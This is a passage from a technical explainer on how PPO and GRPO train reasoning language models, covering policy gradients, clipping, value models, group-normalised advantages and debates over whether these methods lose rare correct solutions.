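# What PPO and GRPO optimise when they train reasoning models, and which solutions they favour

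## How a language model is trained by reward

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) are algorithms for training large language models by reinforcement learning. In both, the model writes answers to problems, a scoring procedure grades them, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers use both to make reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing, often at length, before giving a final answer. Critics argue that both methods make a model better at the solutions it already finds often but cause it to lose the rarer ones.

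### Responses, solutions and the verifier

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far, and picks one at random according to these probabilities. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a fixed prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses, meaning complete texts that include both the reasoning and the final answer. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a policy.

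The reward comes from a verifier, a program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs the submitted code against tests. It usually returns 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. The success rate, p, is the probability that a sampled response to the prompt is correct.

As a running example, suppose a model is asked how many ways some guests can be seated round a table. It answers correctly by solution A 40% of the time, correctly by solution B 10% of the time, and wrongly the remaining 50%, so its success rate is 0.5. Solution A might list the cases one by one, while B uses the symmetry of the table. Each solution is a class of responses, since many different texts can carry out the same method. The verifier checks only the final number, so A and B both earn a reward of 1.

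Suppose training goes as well as it can and wrong responses disappear. The model might then use A 80% of the time and B 20%, keeping the old ratio of four to one, or it might use A every time. The success rate is 1 in both cases, so a developer who watched only the score would see no difference. But the difference matters when there are a few hundred guests, because listing cases is then hopeless and the symmetry argument still works.

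### The policy gradient

Write π(y) for the probability that the model gives response y, and R(y) for that response's reward. The expected reward is

J = Σ π(y) R(y),

where the sum runs over every possible response. In the example it is 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. With rewards of 1 and 0 the expected reward always equals the success rate. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, start from this quantity and derive both PPO and GRPO as ways of increasing it.

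To increase J, an algorithm needs its gradient: the list of rates at which J changes as each of the model's parameters changes. The rewards do not depend on the parameters, only the probabilities do, so

∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y).

Nobody can compute this sum directly, because the possible responses are far too many. It cannot be estimated by sampling either, at least in this form, since it is not an average over responses that the model writes. A standard identity from calculus, ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), repairs that:

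∇J = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y).

Each term is now weighted by π(y), so the sum is the average of R(y) ∇log π(y) over the model's own responses, which is called the policy gradient. The factor ∇log π(y) is the direction in parameter space that makes response y more probable, and the reward sets how far to go in that direction. An algorithm can sample some responses, multiply each one's direction by its reward, average the results and take a small step along that average. This procedure is REINFORCE (Williams, 1992), and the later methods all build on it.

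The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a reward for the whole response is applied to every token in it. A false start that the model later corrected gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem. Shen and colleagues describe this credit as coarse, and much of what later algorithms add is meant to refine it or to work despite its coarseness.

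### Baselines and advantages

With rewards of 1 and 0, correct responses push their own probability up and wrong ones push nothing. They lose ground only because probabilities must sum to one. It would be more informative to ask whether a response did better or worse than usual, and the mathematics allows this for free. Subtract from every reward a number b, the baseline, which may depend on the prompt but not on the response just sampled. The subtraction adds to the average gradient a term of size

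b Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = b Σ ∇π(y) = b ∇1 = 0.

The middle step applies the identity above in reverse, and the last step follows because the probabilities sum to 1 for any parameter values. The expected gradient is therefore unchanged.

A baseline does change how noisy the gradient estimate is. If a verifier gives a reward of 101 for a correct response and 100 for a wrong one, the expected gradient is the same as for 1 and 0, by the argument just given. But in any finite sample, nearly all of the update comes from the 100 points that every response receives, so an algorithm would need an enormous number of samples to detect the one-point difference. Subtracting a baseline of 100.5 turns the rewards into +0.5 and −0.5, which removes the problem.

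The reward minus such a baseline is the response's advantage. The natural baseline is the expected reward, which with a 0/1 verifier is the probability p of a correct response. The advantage is then 1 − p for a correct response and −p for a wrong one. In the example these are +0.5 and −0.5. On an easier prompt with p = 0.9 they would be +0.1 and −0.9, so a wrong response would change the policy much more than a correct one. Single tokens also have advantages. If the model's chance of ending up correct is 0.5 before a token and 0.7 after it, that token has an advantage of 0.2.

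The exact value of p is unknown, so each algorithm estimates it. PPO trains a second network to do this, and GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and averages their rewards. Either way, a response by A and a response by B start out with equal advantages, although the model samples responses by A four times as often.

### What "reward-maximising" means

PPO and GRPO are both commonly called reward-maximising, which means that the objective each training algorithm optimises rises with expected reward. For GRPO, *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) derives this connection in the limit of large groups, where the average update for a prompt is approximately the gradient of expected reward multiplied by a positive factor specific to that prompt. The term does not imply that the trained model wants reward or has any idea of it. The training program computes the reward after a response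 is finished and multiplies it into an update, and there is usually no verifier running when a user later puts a question to the model. A model might acquire the goal of getting reward during training, but showing this would require studying the model, and the algorithm's name is no evidence either way. The term also does not imply that training reaches the maximum, since the algorithm works from a limited number of samples and stops when the developers stop it.

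### Two measurements: KL divergence and pass@k

Developers often want the policy to earn more reward without straying far from the model they started with. They keep a frozen copy of it, the reference model, and measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)].

The KL divergence is the average, over responses that the current policy writes, of the logarithm of how many times as probable each response has become. It is zero when the probabilities have not changed. If solution A goes from 40% to 80% and solution B from 10% to 20%, and the texts within each solution keep their relative frequencies, every response the policy still gives is twice as probable as before. The divergence is then the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69.

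A KL penalty subtracts this quantity, times a coefficient, from the expected reward. With a coefficient of 0.1, the policy in the example would gain 0.5 in expected reward and incur a penalty of 0.07, so the objective would rise by 0.43. Developers may set the coefficient to zero, and then nothing in the objective keeps the policy close to the reference model.

The other measurement, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. For a single prompt with independent samples, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, so the example's success rate of 0.5 gives a pass@4 of 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 0.94. Benchmarks average pass@k over many problems, and when k is large, problems that a model solves only occasionally add considerably to that average. On one prompt, though, pass@k depends only on p for a given k, so the example's pass@4 would still be about 0.94 if the model used A half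 the time and never used B.

### From PPO to the models of 2026

Schulman and colleagues published PPO in 2017 as a general reinforcement learning algorithm. REINFORCE uses each batch of samples for one update, whereas PPO takes several steps on the same batch and clips the incentive to move any one probability too far. PPO became the standard tool for language models with InstructGPT in March 2022. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) summarises the InstructGPT recipe in three steps: fine-tune the model on human demonstrations, train a reward model on human comparisons between responses, then run PPO against that reward model.

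PPO's second network, the critic or value model, has to be about as large as the policy. According to Shen and colleagues, this roughly doubles memory and computation. The critic also learns poorly when rewards are sparse or come only as 1 and 0. In the 2024 DeepSeekMath paper, Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO, which drops the critic and compares each response with others to the same prompt. In November 2024 another open project, Tülu 3, gave the practice of rewarding checkable answers its current name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

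DeepSeek-R1, released on 20 January 2025 according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, made the method famous. DeepSeek also trained a companion model, R1-Zero, without first showing it any worked examples. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study that reconstructs how research projects unfolded, the team ran GRPO directly on the DeepSeek-V3 base model, with rule-based rewards for accuracy and format. For R1 itself, DeepSeek alternated such training with supervised fine-tuning. GRPO spread quickly afterwards, and Wolfe's *GRPO++* calls it the optimiser behind most open-source reasoning models.

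The open-weight models of 2026 still use both algorithms, though often at an earlier stage of a longer recipe. DeepSeek-V4, previewed in April, is typical. DeepSeek first trained separate experts for different domains, by supervised fine-tuning and then by GRPO, and afterwards merged them into a single model by on-policy distillation. In this distillation, the student model writes its own responses, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the relevant expert. Lambert and Timbers trace this use of several teachers to MiMo Flash v2 in January 2026. They attribute its appeal partly to the difficulty of combining mathematics, coding and tool use in one reinforcement learning run, where gains in one area eventually worsen performance in another. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary by genaiassembling, counts nine such teachers for Kimi K3, released in July,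 but does not give the objective used to train them. Not every model follows this practice, and MAI-Thinking-1, from June, stayed closer to the recipe of R1.

The question about B still applies after distillation. If reinforcement learning has trained an expert to stop producing B, training a student to match that expert does nothing to preserve B in the student.

PPO has made a partial comeback. The Chinese developer Z.ai used GRPO for its earlier GLM models but switched to PPO for GLM-5.2, whose weights NVIDIA's *z ai glm 5.2* (2026) dates to 16 June. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* attributes the switch to the length of the tasks. Debugging or optimising a large program took so many steps that the team split individual attempts into pieces, and it could not easily average over the pieces as GRPO requires. PPO's critic can judge each attempt without comparing it with the others.

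Much less is known about the closed laboratories. The tutorial *Latest Research Advances (2025–2026)* points out that OpenAI, for example, has not published complete technical reports on its reasoning models o1 and o3. Most of what outsiders know about how these algorithms affect trained models therefore comes from models with open weights.

### The charge against both methods

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *FlowRL* that reward-maximising methods such as PPO and GRPO tend to "over-optimize dominant reward signals" and neglect valid lines of reasoning that occur less often. They regard this as a fundamental limitation of the objective, which makes a model's reasoning less diverse and the model less able to generalise. They propose training the model towards a target distribution over responses instead.

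The charge combines an observation, that trained models lose rare correct solutions, with a diagnosis, that maximising reward is the cause. The observation could be right even if the diagnosis is wrong. "Dominant" is also ambiguous. If some responses earn more reward than others, a method that maximises reward will favour them, as its designers intended. But in the seating problem, A and B both earn exactly 1. A is dominant only in the sense that the model already finds it four times as often, and the formula for expected reward does not include how often the model found a solution before training.

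## PPO: the clipped objective and the value model

PPO maximises a substitute for expected reward that it can compute from samples generated by a slightly older version of the model. One part of this substitute, clipping, depends on how probable each token was under that older version.

### The probability ratio

Writing responses takes up much of the cost of training, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step the policy has changed, and the samples now come from its predecessor, π_old. PPO corrects for this by weighting each token with a probability ratio,

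r_t = π(y_t) / π_old(y_t),

where y_t is the t-th token of the response and both probabilities are conditional on the prompt and the text before that token. (Lower-case r is a ratio; capital R is still the reward.) A token that had a probability of 10% when the model sampled it and has 12% now has a ratio of 1.2.

The exact weight for a whole response is the product of its token ratios. That product is unusable for long responses, because a thousand tokens with ratios of 1.01 give a weight of about 21,000. PPO instead weights each token by its own ratio r_t, which is a reasonable approximation while the two policies are close. The simplest objective is the average of r_t A_t over all tokens, where A_t is the token's advantage. Its gradient is the average of r_t A_t ∇log π(y_t), which equals the policy gradient when every ratio is 1.

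This simple objective does not limit how large a ratio can grow. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. It averaged −0.39, because it did far worse than the random policy on one task. With clipping, the average was 0.82.

### When clipping stops the gradient

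PPO's clipped objective is the average over tokens of

min( r_t A_t , clip(r_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t ).

The clip function leaves a ratio alone if it lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise replaces it with the nearer end of that range. The usual ε is 0.2, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2. Inside the range the two terms are equal and the gradient is the ordinary one, whether the advantage is positive or negative. Outside it, the result depends on the sign of the advantage:

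| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 1.3 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 | zero |
| +0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 | raises the token |
| −0.5 | 0.7 | −0.35 | −0.40 | −0.40 | zero |
| −0.5 | 1.3 | −0.65 | −0.60 | −0.65 | lowers the token |

The gradient vanishes when a token's probability has moved past the limit in the direction its advantage favours, because the minimum is then the clipped term, which no longer changes with the policy. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the minimum is the unclipped term and the gradient moves it back. Schulman and colleagues call the clipped objective a pessimistic bound because it is never higher than the unclipped one.

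Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability ratio past the limit, but it does not prevent the ratio from going past it. All tokens share the model's parameters, so updates meant for other tokens can still push the ratio too far. At the first step on each batch, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect until the second step.

### The value model

PPO computes its advantages using a value model, or critic, which predicts the final reward from the prompt and the text so far. V_t is the prediction just before token t. With a 0/1 verifier, V_t estimates the probability that the response will be correct. Training reduces the squared difference between the value model's predictions and the rewards that followed.

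A first measure of a token's credit is the change in the prediction when that token appears:

δ_t = R_t + γ V_{t+1} − V_t.

Here R_t is the reward that arrives at token t. It is zero until the last token, where the verifier's reward comes in, and there is no further prediction after that. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Generalised advantage estimation adds up the present and later changes with shrinking weights:

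A_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

The second parameter, λ, sets how much the estimate relies on the value model. At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the immediate change in the value model's prediction. Shen and colleagues explain that this estimate has little noise but is affected by the value model's mistakes. At λ = 1, the estimate uses the actual outcome and is noisier.

Suppose a correct response has four tokens, and the predictions before them are 0.5, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. With γ = 1 the changes are −0.1, +0.3, +0.2 and +0.1. At λ = 0 the first token gets an advantage of −0.1, although the response succeeded. At λ = 1 it gets the sum of all four changes, which is 0.5. Each prediction in that sum enters once with a plus and once with a minus, except the first, so what remains is

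A_t = R − V_t,

the final reward minus the predicted success. The advantages of the four tokens are 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

*SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that setting both parameters to 1 is standard for reasoning models because responses are long and the only reward comes at the end. At λ = 0.95, the last change in prediction would have a weight of less than 1% in the advantage of a token 100 places earlier. Information about success or failure would then reach early tokens almost entirely through the value model.

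When γ and λ are both 1, an inaccurate value model makes the gradient noisier but doesn't change its average direction, because V_t depends only on the text before token t and so acts as a baseline. When λ is below 1, the value model's predictions also replace part of the outcome, so their errors make the average direction wrong.

### Long reasoning and the critic

The noise can still spoil training. Wang and colleagues plotted a critic's predictions along correct and incorrect responses and found that the critic distinguished the two only near the end, a pattern they call the tail effect. On correct responses, the prediction rose late and the advantages then shrank to almost nothing. On incorrect ones, the critic did not assign lower values to the intermediate steps. Small advantages near the end are reasonable, since the answer is usually settled by then, but the critic's prediction had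 not changed at the decisive step, so credit depended more on a token's position than on its contribution.

Their replacement, SPPO, predicts success once, from the prompt alone, and gives every token the same advantage, R − V(prompt). They compared it with ordinary PPO on two models that already had some training in reasoning. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, PPO slightly lowered the average score over five mathematics benchmarks, from 44.96 to 44.06, while SPPO raised it to 48.06. On the 7-billion-parameter model, PPO raised the average from 52.49 to 56.44, and SPPO raised it to 58.11. SPPO did about as well on the larger model when the critic had only 1.5 billion parameters (58.56), so predicting whether a problem is solvable seems to be much easier than solving it.

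Wang and colleagues attribute PPO's problems partly to bias from the critic. But they set both γ and λ to 1 in their PPO runs, and with those settings critic errors cannot bias the average gradient, so noise is the more likely cause.

Nor has the criticism settled the matter in practice, since Z.ai went back to PPO and its critic for the long tasks of GLM-5.2.

### What PPO maximises

When developers use PPO to train on human feedback, they also put a KL penalty into the reward by subtracting β log [π(y_t) / π_ref(y_t)] for each token, where β is the penalty's coefficient. Summed over each response and averaged over responses, the subtracted terms equal β times the KL divergence. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025), which compares ways of applying the penalty, shows that putting it in the reward gives the correct gradient on average, provided the samples come from the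 current policy.

With γ and λ at 1, PPO therefore follows the gradient of

J − β KL,

expected reward less the KL penalty, at the first step on each batch. Three things make it depart from this. If λ is below 1, the value model's errors bias the gradient. From the second step on, clipping drops some tokens from the update, and the token ratios correct only approximately for the change in policy. Many implementations also rescale the advantages of a whole batch to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. This last change is mild, because it multiplies every prompt's advantages by the same number and so affects the length of the step much more than its direction.

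Many reasoning runs set β to zero. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the penalty on the grounds that a reasoning model has to move far from its starting point.

### How the upper limit treats rare tokens

With a clipping range of 0.2, a token that starts at 1% probability gets no further upward push once it reaches 1.2%. A token that starts above about 83% can never reach its limit, because the limit is over 100%. For a token at 90%, it would be 108%. *DAPO* gives the 1% and 90% examples and reports that the tokens that hit the upper limit in training had an average probability below 20%.

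The limit applies to one round of updates, because π_old is reset with each new batch. Clipping therefore slows a rare token's rise without capping its probability over the whole run. A token that reached the limit every round would go from 1% to over 50% in 22 rounds, but it can rise only if it keeps appearing in rewarded samples.

The effect of clipping also depends on whether one compares the gap between two probabilities or their ratio. Suppose the first word of a response to the seating problem decides the method, and the model gives a 40% probability to the word that opens solution A and 10% to the word that opens solution B. One round can raise these to 48% and 12%. The gap widens from 30 points to 36, but the ratio stays at four to one. Clipping changes the ratio only when it limits one token more than the other, and it tends to limit the rarer token more. A language model computes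 a score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. The same small increase in score raises the log-probability of a 1% token about ten times as much as that of a 90% token. Without clipping, rare tokens would therefore grow by larger factors, so they reach the limit first.

Clipping affects few tokens, usually under 1% in GRPO training according to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), but those tokens may be important. *DLER* (2025) found that they tend to be improbable tokens at points where the model is uncertain how to continue, often words that start a new step of reasoning.

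### Entropy and the two limits

Most research on clipping measures entropy, the model's average uncertainty about the next token. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability. It is only a rough guide to the variety of solutions, since a model could vary its wording freely and still use the same solution every time.

In early runs with PPO and GRPO, the DAPO team saw entropy fall quickly until some groups of responses were nearly identical. They raised the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28, which they call Clip-Higher, and left the lower one at 0.2 because widening it would let updates push the probabilities of rare tokens down to zero. Entropy stayed higher, and the score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 36 to 38 when they added this change. The whole system, which also filters out groups that are all correct or all wrong, raised the score from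 30 to 50. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the wider limit helped to retain entropy in prolonged training, but in the runs that *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes, it only delayed the collapse. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) found that tokens at uncertain points still often hit the wider limit.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) explains why the two limits have opposite effects on entropy. One token is close to certain at most positions in a text. In the model they examined, some token had a probability of at least 90% at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. As a result, the tokens whose ratios leave the range are mostly the rare alternatives. The upper limit stops their probabilities from rising further, which lowers entropy, and the lower limit stops them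 from falling further, which raises it. With both limits at 0.2 and random rewards, the upper limit had the stronger effect. The proof assumes a much simplified model, but the effects had the same directions when Park and colleagues switched each limit on and off in a real model.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on correct rewards, three times for each setting. Average pass@32 over four mathematics benchmarks was 58.5% without the upper limit, 53.5% with both limits and 50.2% without the lower limit. Average accuracy on a single attempt was almost the same with and without the upper limit (38.2% and 38.0%). These results fit the idea that the upper limit causes a model to lose some correct responses that it produces only rarely. But the upper limit cannot be the only cause of falling entropy, because in a similar experiment on a smaller model entropy fell under correct rewards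 even without it.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO*, blame a different part of the rule, the last row of the table above. When the advantage is negative and the ratio is high, the rule does not limit the size of the downward push. This is especially dangerous in GRPO, which gives every token of a failed response the same negative advantage, even those in sound steps. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, GRPO lowered average pass@64 on three competitions from 53.3% to 49.7%. A version that bounds the ratio in all four cases raised it to 55.3%, but DAPO's wider upper limit raised it to the same level, so the result does not show which part of the rule matters more.

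Higher entropy doesn't always mean that a model has kept its rare solutions. *POPE* (2026) suggests that on hard problems, the model cannot learn a rare correct response as a whole from a few updates. The updates disproportionately raise the probability of some of the response's tokens, often words such as "Wait" that signal a change of direction. Entropy rises because the model becomes less certain of its next token, even though it hasn't learned the solution.

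Two later algorithms treat the ratio differently. GSPO clips a single ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of the token ratios. CISPO uses each token's ratio as a weight and limits that weight, so tokens beyond the limit still contribute to the update.

### Random rewards

If clipping favours probable tokens, it might strengthen a model's habits even when the rewards carry no information, as *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) argues. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on random rewards raised its score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The model already often reasoned by writing code, without running it, and the share of responses that did so rose from 65% to over 90%. Llama and OLMo models often gained nothing.

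Rewards assigned by fair coin flips should not push a policy in any direction on average. Each set of flips is as likely as the opposite set, which reverses every advantage, so the updates cancel. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for GRPO without clipping. Clipping breaks the symmetry, so it is a plausible cause when random rewards do shift a policy in a consistent direction.

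Chen and colleagues dispute this on two grounds. In their runs with the same model, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the larger part averages out to zero, while a small bias in a constant direction can add up over hundreds of steps. Their second argument, that scores often still improved with clipping switched off, is more convincing. Mao and colleagues note that Shao and colleagues had themselves seen occasional good runs without clipping.

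*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues instead that the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for a Llama model, according to the summary in *Checking the Checkers* (2026). On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. But memorization can't explain all the gains either, because Mao and colleagues saw gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems.

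Two checkpoints of one OLMo model, taken at different points in its original training, were trained on identical responses with identical random rewards. On one set of responses, the later checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9, so the gain depends heavily on the model that training starts from. Chance also has a large effect. In another experiment, four of eight runs from the later checkpoint rose from 13.5% accuracy to at least 59%, and those four accounted for most of the average gain.

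The findings on entropy are more consistent. Chen and colleagues found that under random rewards, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. Park and colleagues also found that it fell with clipping, in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. Clipping can therefore concentrate a policy on what it already tends to write, even when the rewards contain no information. This does not necessarily raise the score, and some runs improved without clipping, so clipping cannot fully explain the gains.

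## GRPO: advantages from a group, and what they maximise

GRPO keeps PPO's probability ratios and clipping but takes its baseline from a group of responses to the same prompt. It then divides the advantages by the spread of the group's rewards, which changes the objective.

### One round of GRPO

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, set out the following steps for each prompt in a batch:

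1. Sample a group of G responses from the current policy.
2. Score them, which gives the rewards R_1 to R_G.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. Divide each difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
5. Use the result as the advantage of every token in that response.
6. Take one or more gradient steps on PPO's clipped objective, averaged over the tokens of each response and then over the responses, with a KL penalty.

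Steps 3 and 4 produce the group-normalised advantage:

A_i = (R_i − mean) / std.

GRPO's advantage, unlike PPO's, is the same for every token of a response. Shao and colleagues also tried rewarding each step of reasoning separately. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised rewards for its step and all later ones.

In its main experiment, DeepSeekMath trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions, sampling 64 responses per question and scoring them with a learned reward model instead of a verifier. The model's score on the MATH benchmark rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. Training took only one gradient step per batch, so clipping had no effect.

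### The advantages with a 0/1 verifier

Suppose k of the G responses are correct, and write p̂ = k/G for the group's share of correct responses, which is an estimate of the success rate p. The mean reward is p̂. The variance is the mean of the squared rewards minus the square of the mean, and since 1 and 0 are their own squares, it equals p̂ − p̂² = p̂(1 − p̂). The standard deviation σ is therefore √(p̂(1 − p̂)), and the advantages are

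correct: (1 − p̂) / σ = √((1 − p̂) / p̂)

wrong: −p̂ / σ = −√(p̂ / (1 − p̂)).

For a group of eight this gives:

| Correct responses | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Standard deviation | Correct / wrong without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | +0.875 / −0.125 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | +0.75 / −0.25 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | +0.50 / −0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | +0.125 / −0.875 |

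The rarer outcome in a group gets the advantage of larger magnitude. The advantages add up to zero, so one correct response at +2.65 balances seven wrong ones at −0.38 each. If all eight responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero. Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero in that case.

### The update as a contrast between right and wrong

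The gradient of a response's log-probability, ∇log π(y_i), is called its score vector in statistics, which has nothing to do with the verifier's score. Write s_i for it. At the first gradient step, and leaving aside the KL penalty and the averaging over tokens, the update for one prompt is

g = (1/G) Σ A_i s_i.

Let s̄₊ be the average score vector of the correct responses and s̄₋ that of the wrong ones. The correct responses make up a share p̂ of the group, so they contribute p̂ √((1 − p̂)/p̂) s̄₊, which simplifies to σ s̄₊. The wrong ones contribute −(1 − p̂) √(p̂/(1 − p̂)) s̄₋, or −σ s̄₋. Therefore

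g = σ (s̄₊ − s̄₋).

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calls this the group-standard-deviation identity. It holds for any group size and any number of parameters. The update moves the policy towards the average correct response and away from the average wrong one, by an amount proportional to σ. Without GRPO's division by σ, this factor would be σ². For groups of eight, the factor is 0.33 with one correct response and 0.50 with four. Without the division, it would be 0.11 and 0.25, a much wider relative gap.

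*When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) extends the contrast to later steps on the same batch. Using one probability ratio per response, it rewrites the clipped objective as σ times the amount by which the average ratio of the correct responses exceeds that of the wrong ones. In these averages, a correct response's ratio is capped at 1 + ε, and a wrong response's ratio is raised to 1 − ε if it is lower.

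σ is better understood as the strength of the useful part of the update than as the distance the parameters move. Bay and Yearick describe it as the size of the learning signal, which is literally true in the one-parameter model they use for most of their calculations, where the contrast s̄₊ − s̄₋ always equals 1. In a language model the contrast also varies in length, and tends to be longer when one side has only one response, because no other responses average out that response's peculiarities. The squared advantages in a mixed group always add up to G, so if the score vectors were equally long and at right angles to each other, the update would have the same length for one correct response as for four.

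### Why subtracting the mean is harmless

The group mean is not strictly a valid baseline, since it includes the reward of the response being judged. The leave-one-out baseline, used in an algorithm called RLOO, avoids the problem by averaging only the other G − 1 rewards. Call that average b_i. The group's total reward is R_i + (G − 1) b_i, so

R_i − mean = R_i − [R_i + (G − 1) b_i] / G = ((G − 1)/G) (R_i − b_i).

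The two advantages differ only by a constant factor. With one correct response in eight, the leave-one-out advantage of that response is 1 − 0 = 1, and the 0.875 in the table is seven eighths of this. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) states that using the full group mean scales the expected gradient by (G − 1)/G, which a slightly higher learning rate offsets. Subtracting the mean therefore leaves the objective unchanged, and without the division GRPO would follow the gradient of the mean success rate over the prompts.

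### The objective implied by the division

GRPO's stated objective is a poor guide to what the algorithm maximises. At the first step on a batch, every ratio is 1, so apart from the KL term the objective equals the average advantage, which is zero for every policy. Only the objective's gradient is informative, so finding what GRPO maximises means finding the function whose gradient is the average update.

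In a large group, p̂ is close to the true success rate p, and the advantage is close to (R − p)/√(p(1 − p)). The average of (R − p) ∇log π(y) is the gradient of expected reward, ∇p. The average update for a prompt is therefore

∇p / √(p(1 − p)).

By the chain rule, this is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, whose derivative with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). The function rises from 0 at p = 0 to π ≈ 3.14 at p = 1, and it is steepest near the two ends. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) derives this objective. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) also derives it and shows that GRPO's update matches a leave-one-out update on 2 arcsin √p. Statisticians have long applied the same transformation to proportions because it makes the sampling noise roughly equal at every value of p.

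Davis and Recht also give a formula for groups of any size. If s of the other G − 1 responses are correct, take the advantage that a correct response would get and subtract the advantage that a wrong one would get. The average of this difference over s is the weight that GRPO gives to a small gain in the prompt's success rate. Their formula yields the following weights:

| Success rate | Without the division | G = 8 | G = 64 | Very large groups |
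|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 2.6 | 6.7 | 10.1 |

The first column of weights leaves out the constant (G − 1)/G. The weights are symmetrical, so prompts with success rates of 0.05 and 0.95 get the same weight. In small groups the weight cannot exceed √(G − 1), which is 2.65 for eight responses. This limit is the advantage of a single correct response, and a group of eight with any correct responses to a very hard prompt usually has only one. The arcsine objective therefore overstates the weight of very hard prompts at the group sizes developers use.

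A prompt with a larger weight can still produce a smaller update, because the update is the weight times ∇p, and ∇p usually shrinks when the success rate is close to 0 or 1. In a one-parameter logistic model, ∇p is p(1 − p), so the average update in large groups is √(p(1 − p)). A prompt with a success rate of 0.05 then moves the policy 44% as much as one with a success rate of 0.5, compared with 19% without dividing by the standard deviation. Prompts with a success rate of 0.5 still have the largest effect under GRPO, but by a smaller margin.

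Bay and Yearick applied this model to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with known solve rates for Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts. They calculated that extreme prompts, those solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time, would contribute 13.9% of the total gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. The share from prompts solved 40% to 60% of the time would fall from 22.8% to 17.5%. These figures are for very large groups. In a simulation with groups of eight, extreme prompts contributed 14.3% without the division and 17.0% with it.

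Scaling the update differently changes the objective. Davis and Recht show that sampling a group and fine-tuning on the average of its correct responses comes close to maximising log p. This method weights each prompt by 1/p, which is 20 at a success rate of 0.05, so it favours hard prompts far more than GRPO does. It gives little weight to prompts that the model has nearly mastered. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation approximately maximises the log-odds, log [p/(1 − p)].

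### Dr. GRPO's objections

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call the extra weight on extreme prompts "difficulty bias" and regard it as a mistake. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

Their other objection is to averaging over tokens. The true policy gradient sums the contributions of a response's tokens, whereas GRPO divides that sum by the response's length. The update for a response y with advantage A and length |y| is then (A/|y|) ∇log π(y), which is what ordinary policy gradient would produce if the response had earned a reward of A/|y|. When half the group is correct, a wrong response of 500 tokens in effect earns −0.002 and one of 2,000 tokens earns −0.0005. The policy can therefore increase this effective reward by making its wrong responses longer. Among correct responses,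 shorter ones earn more.

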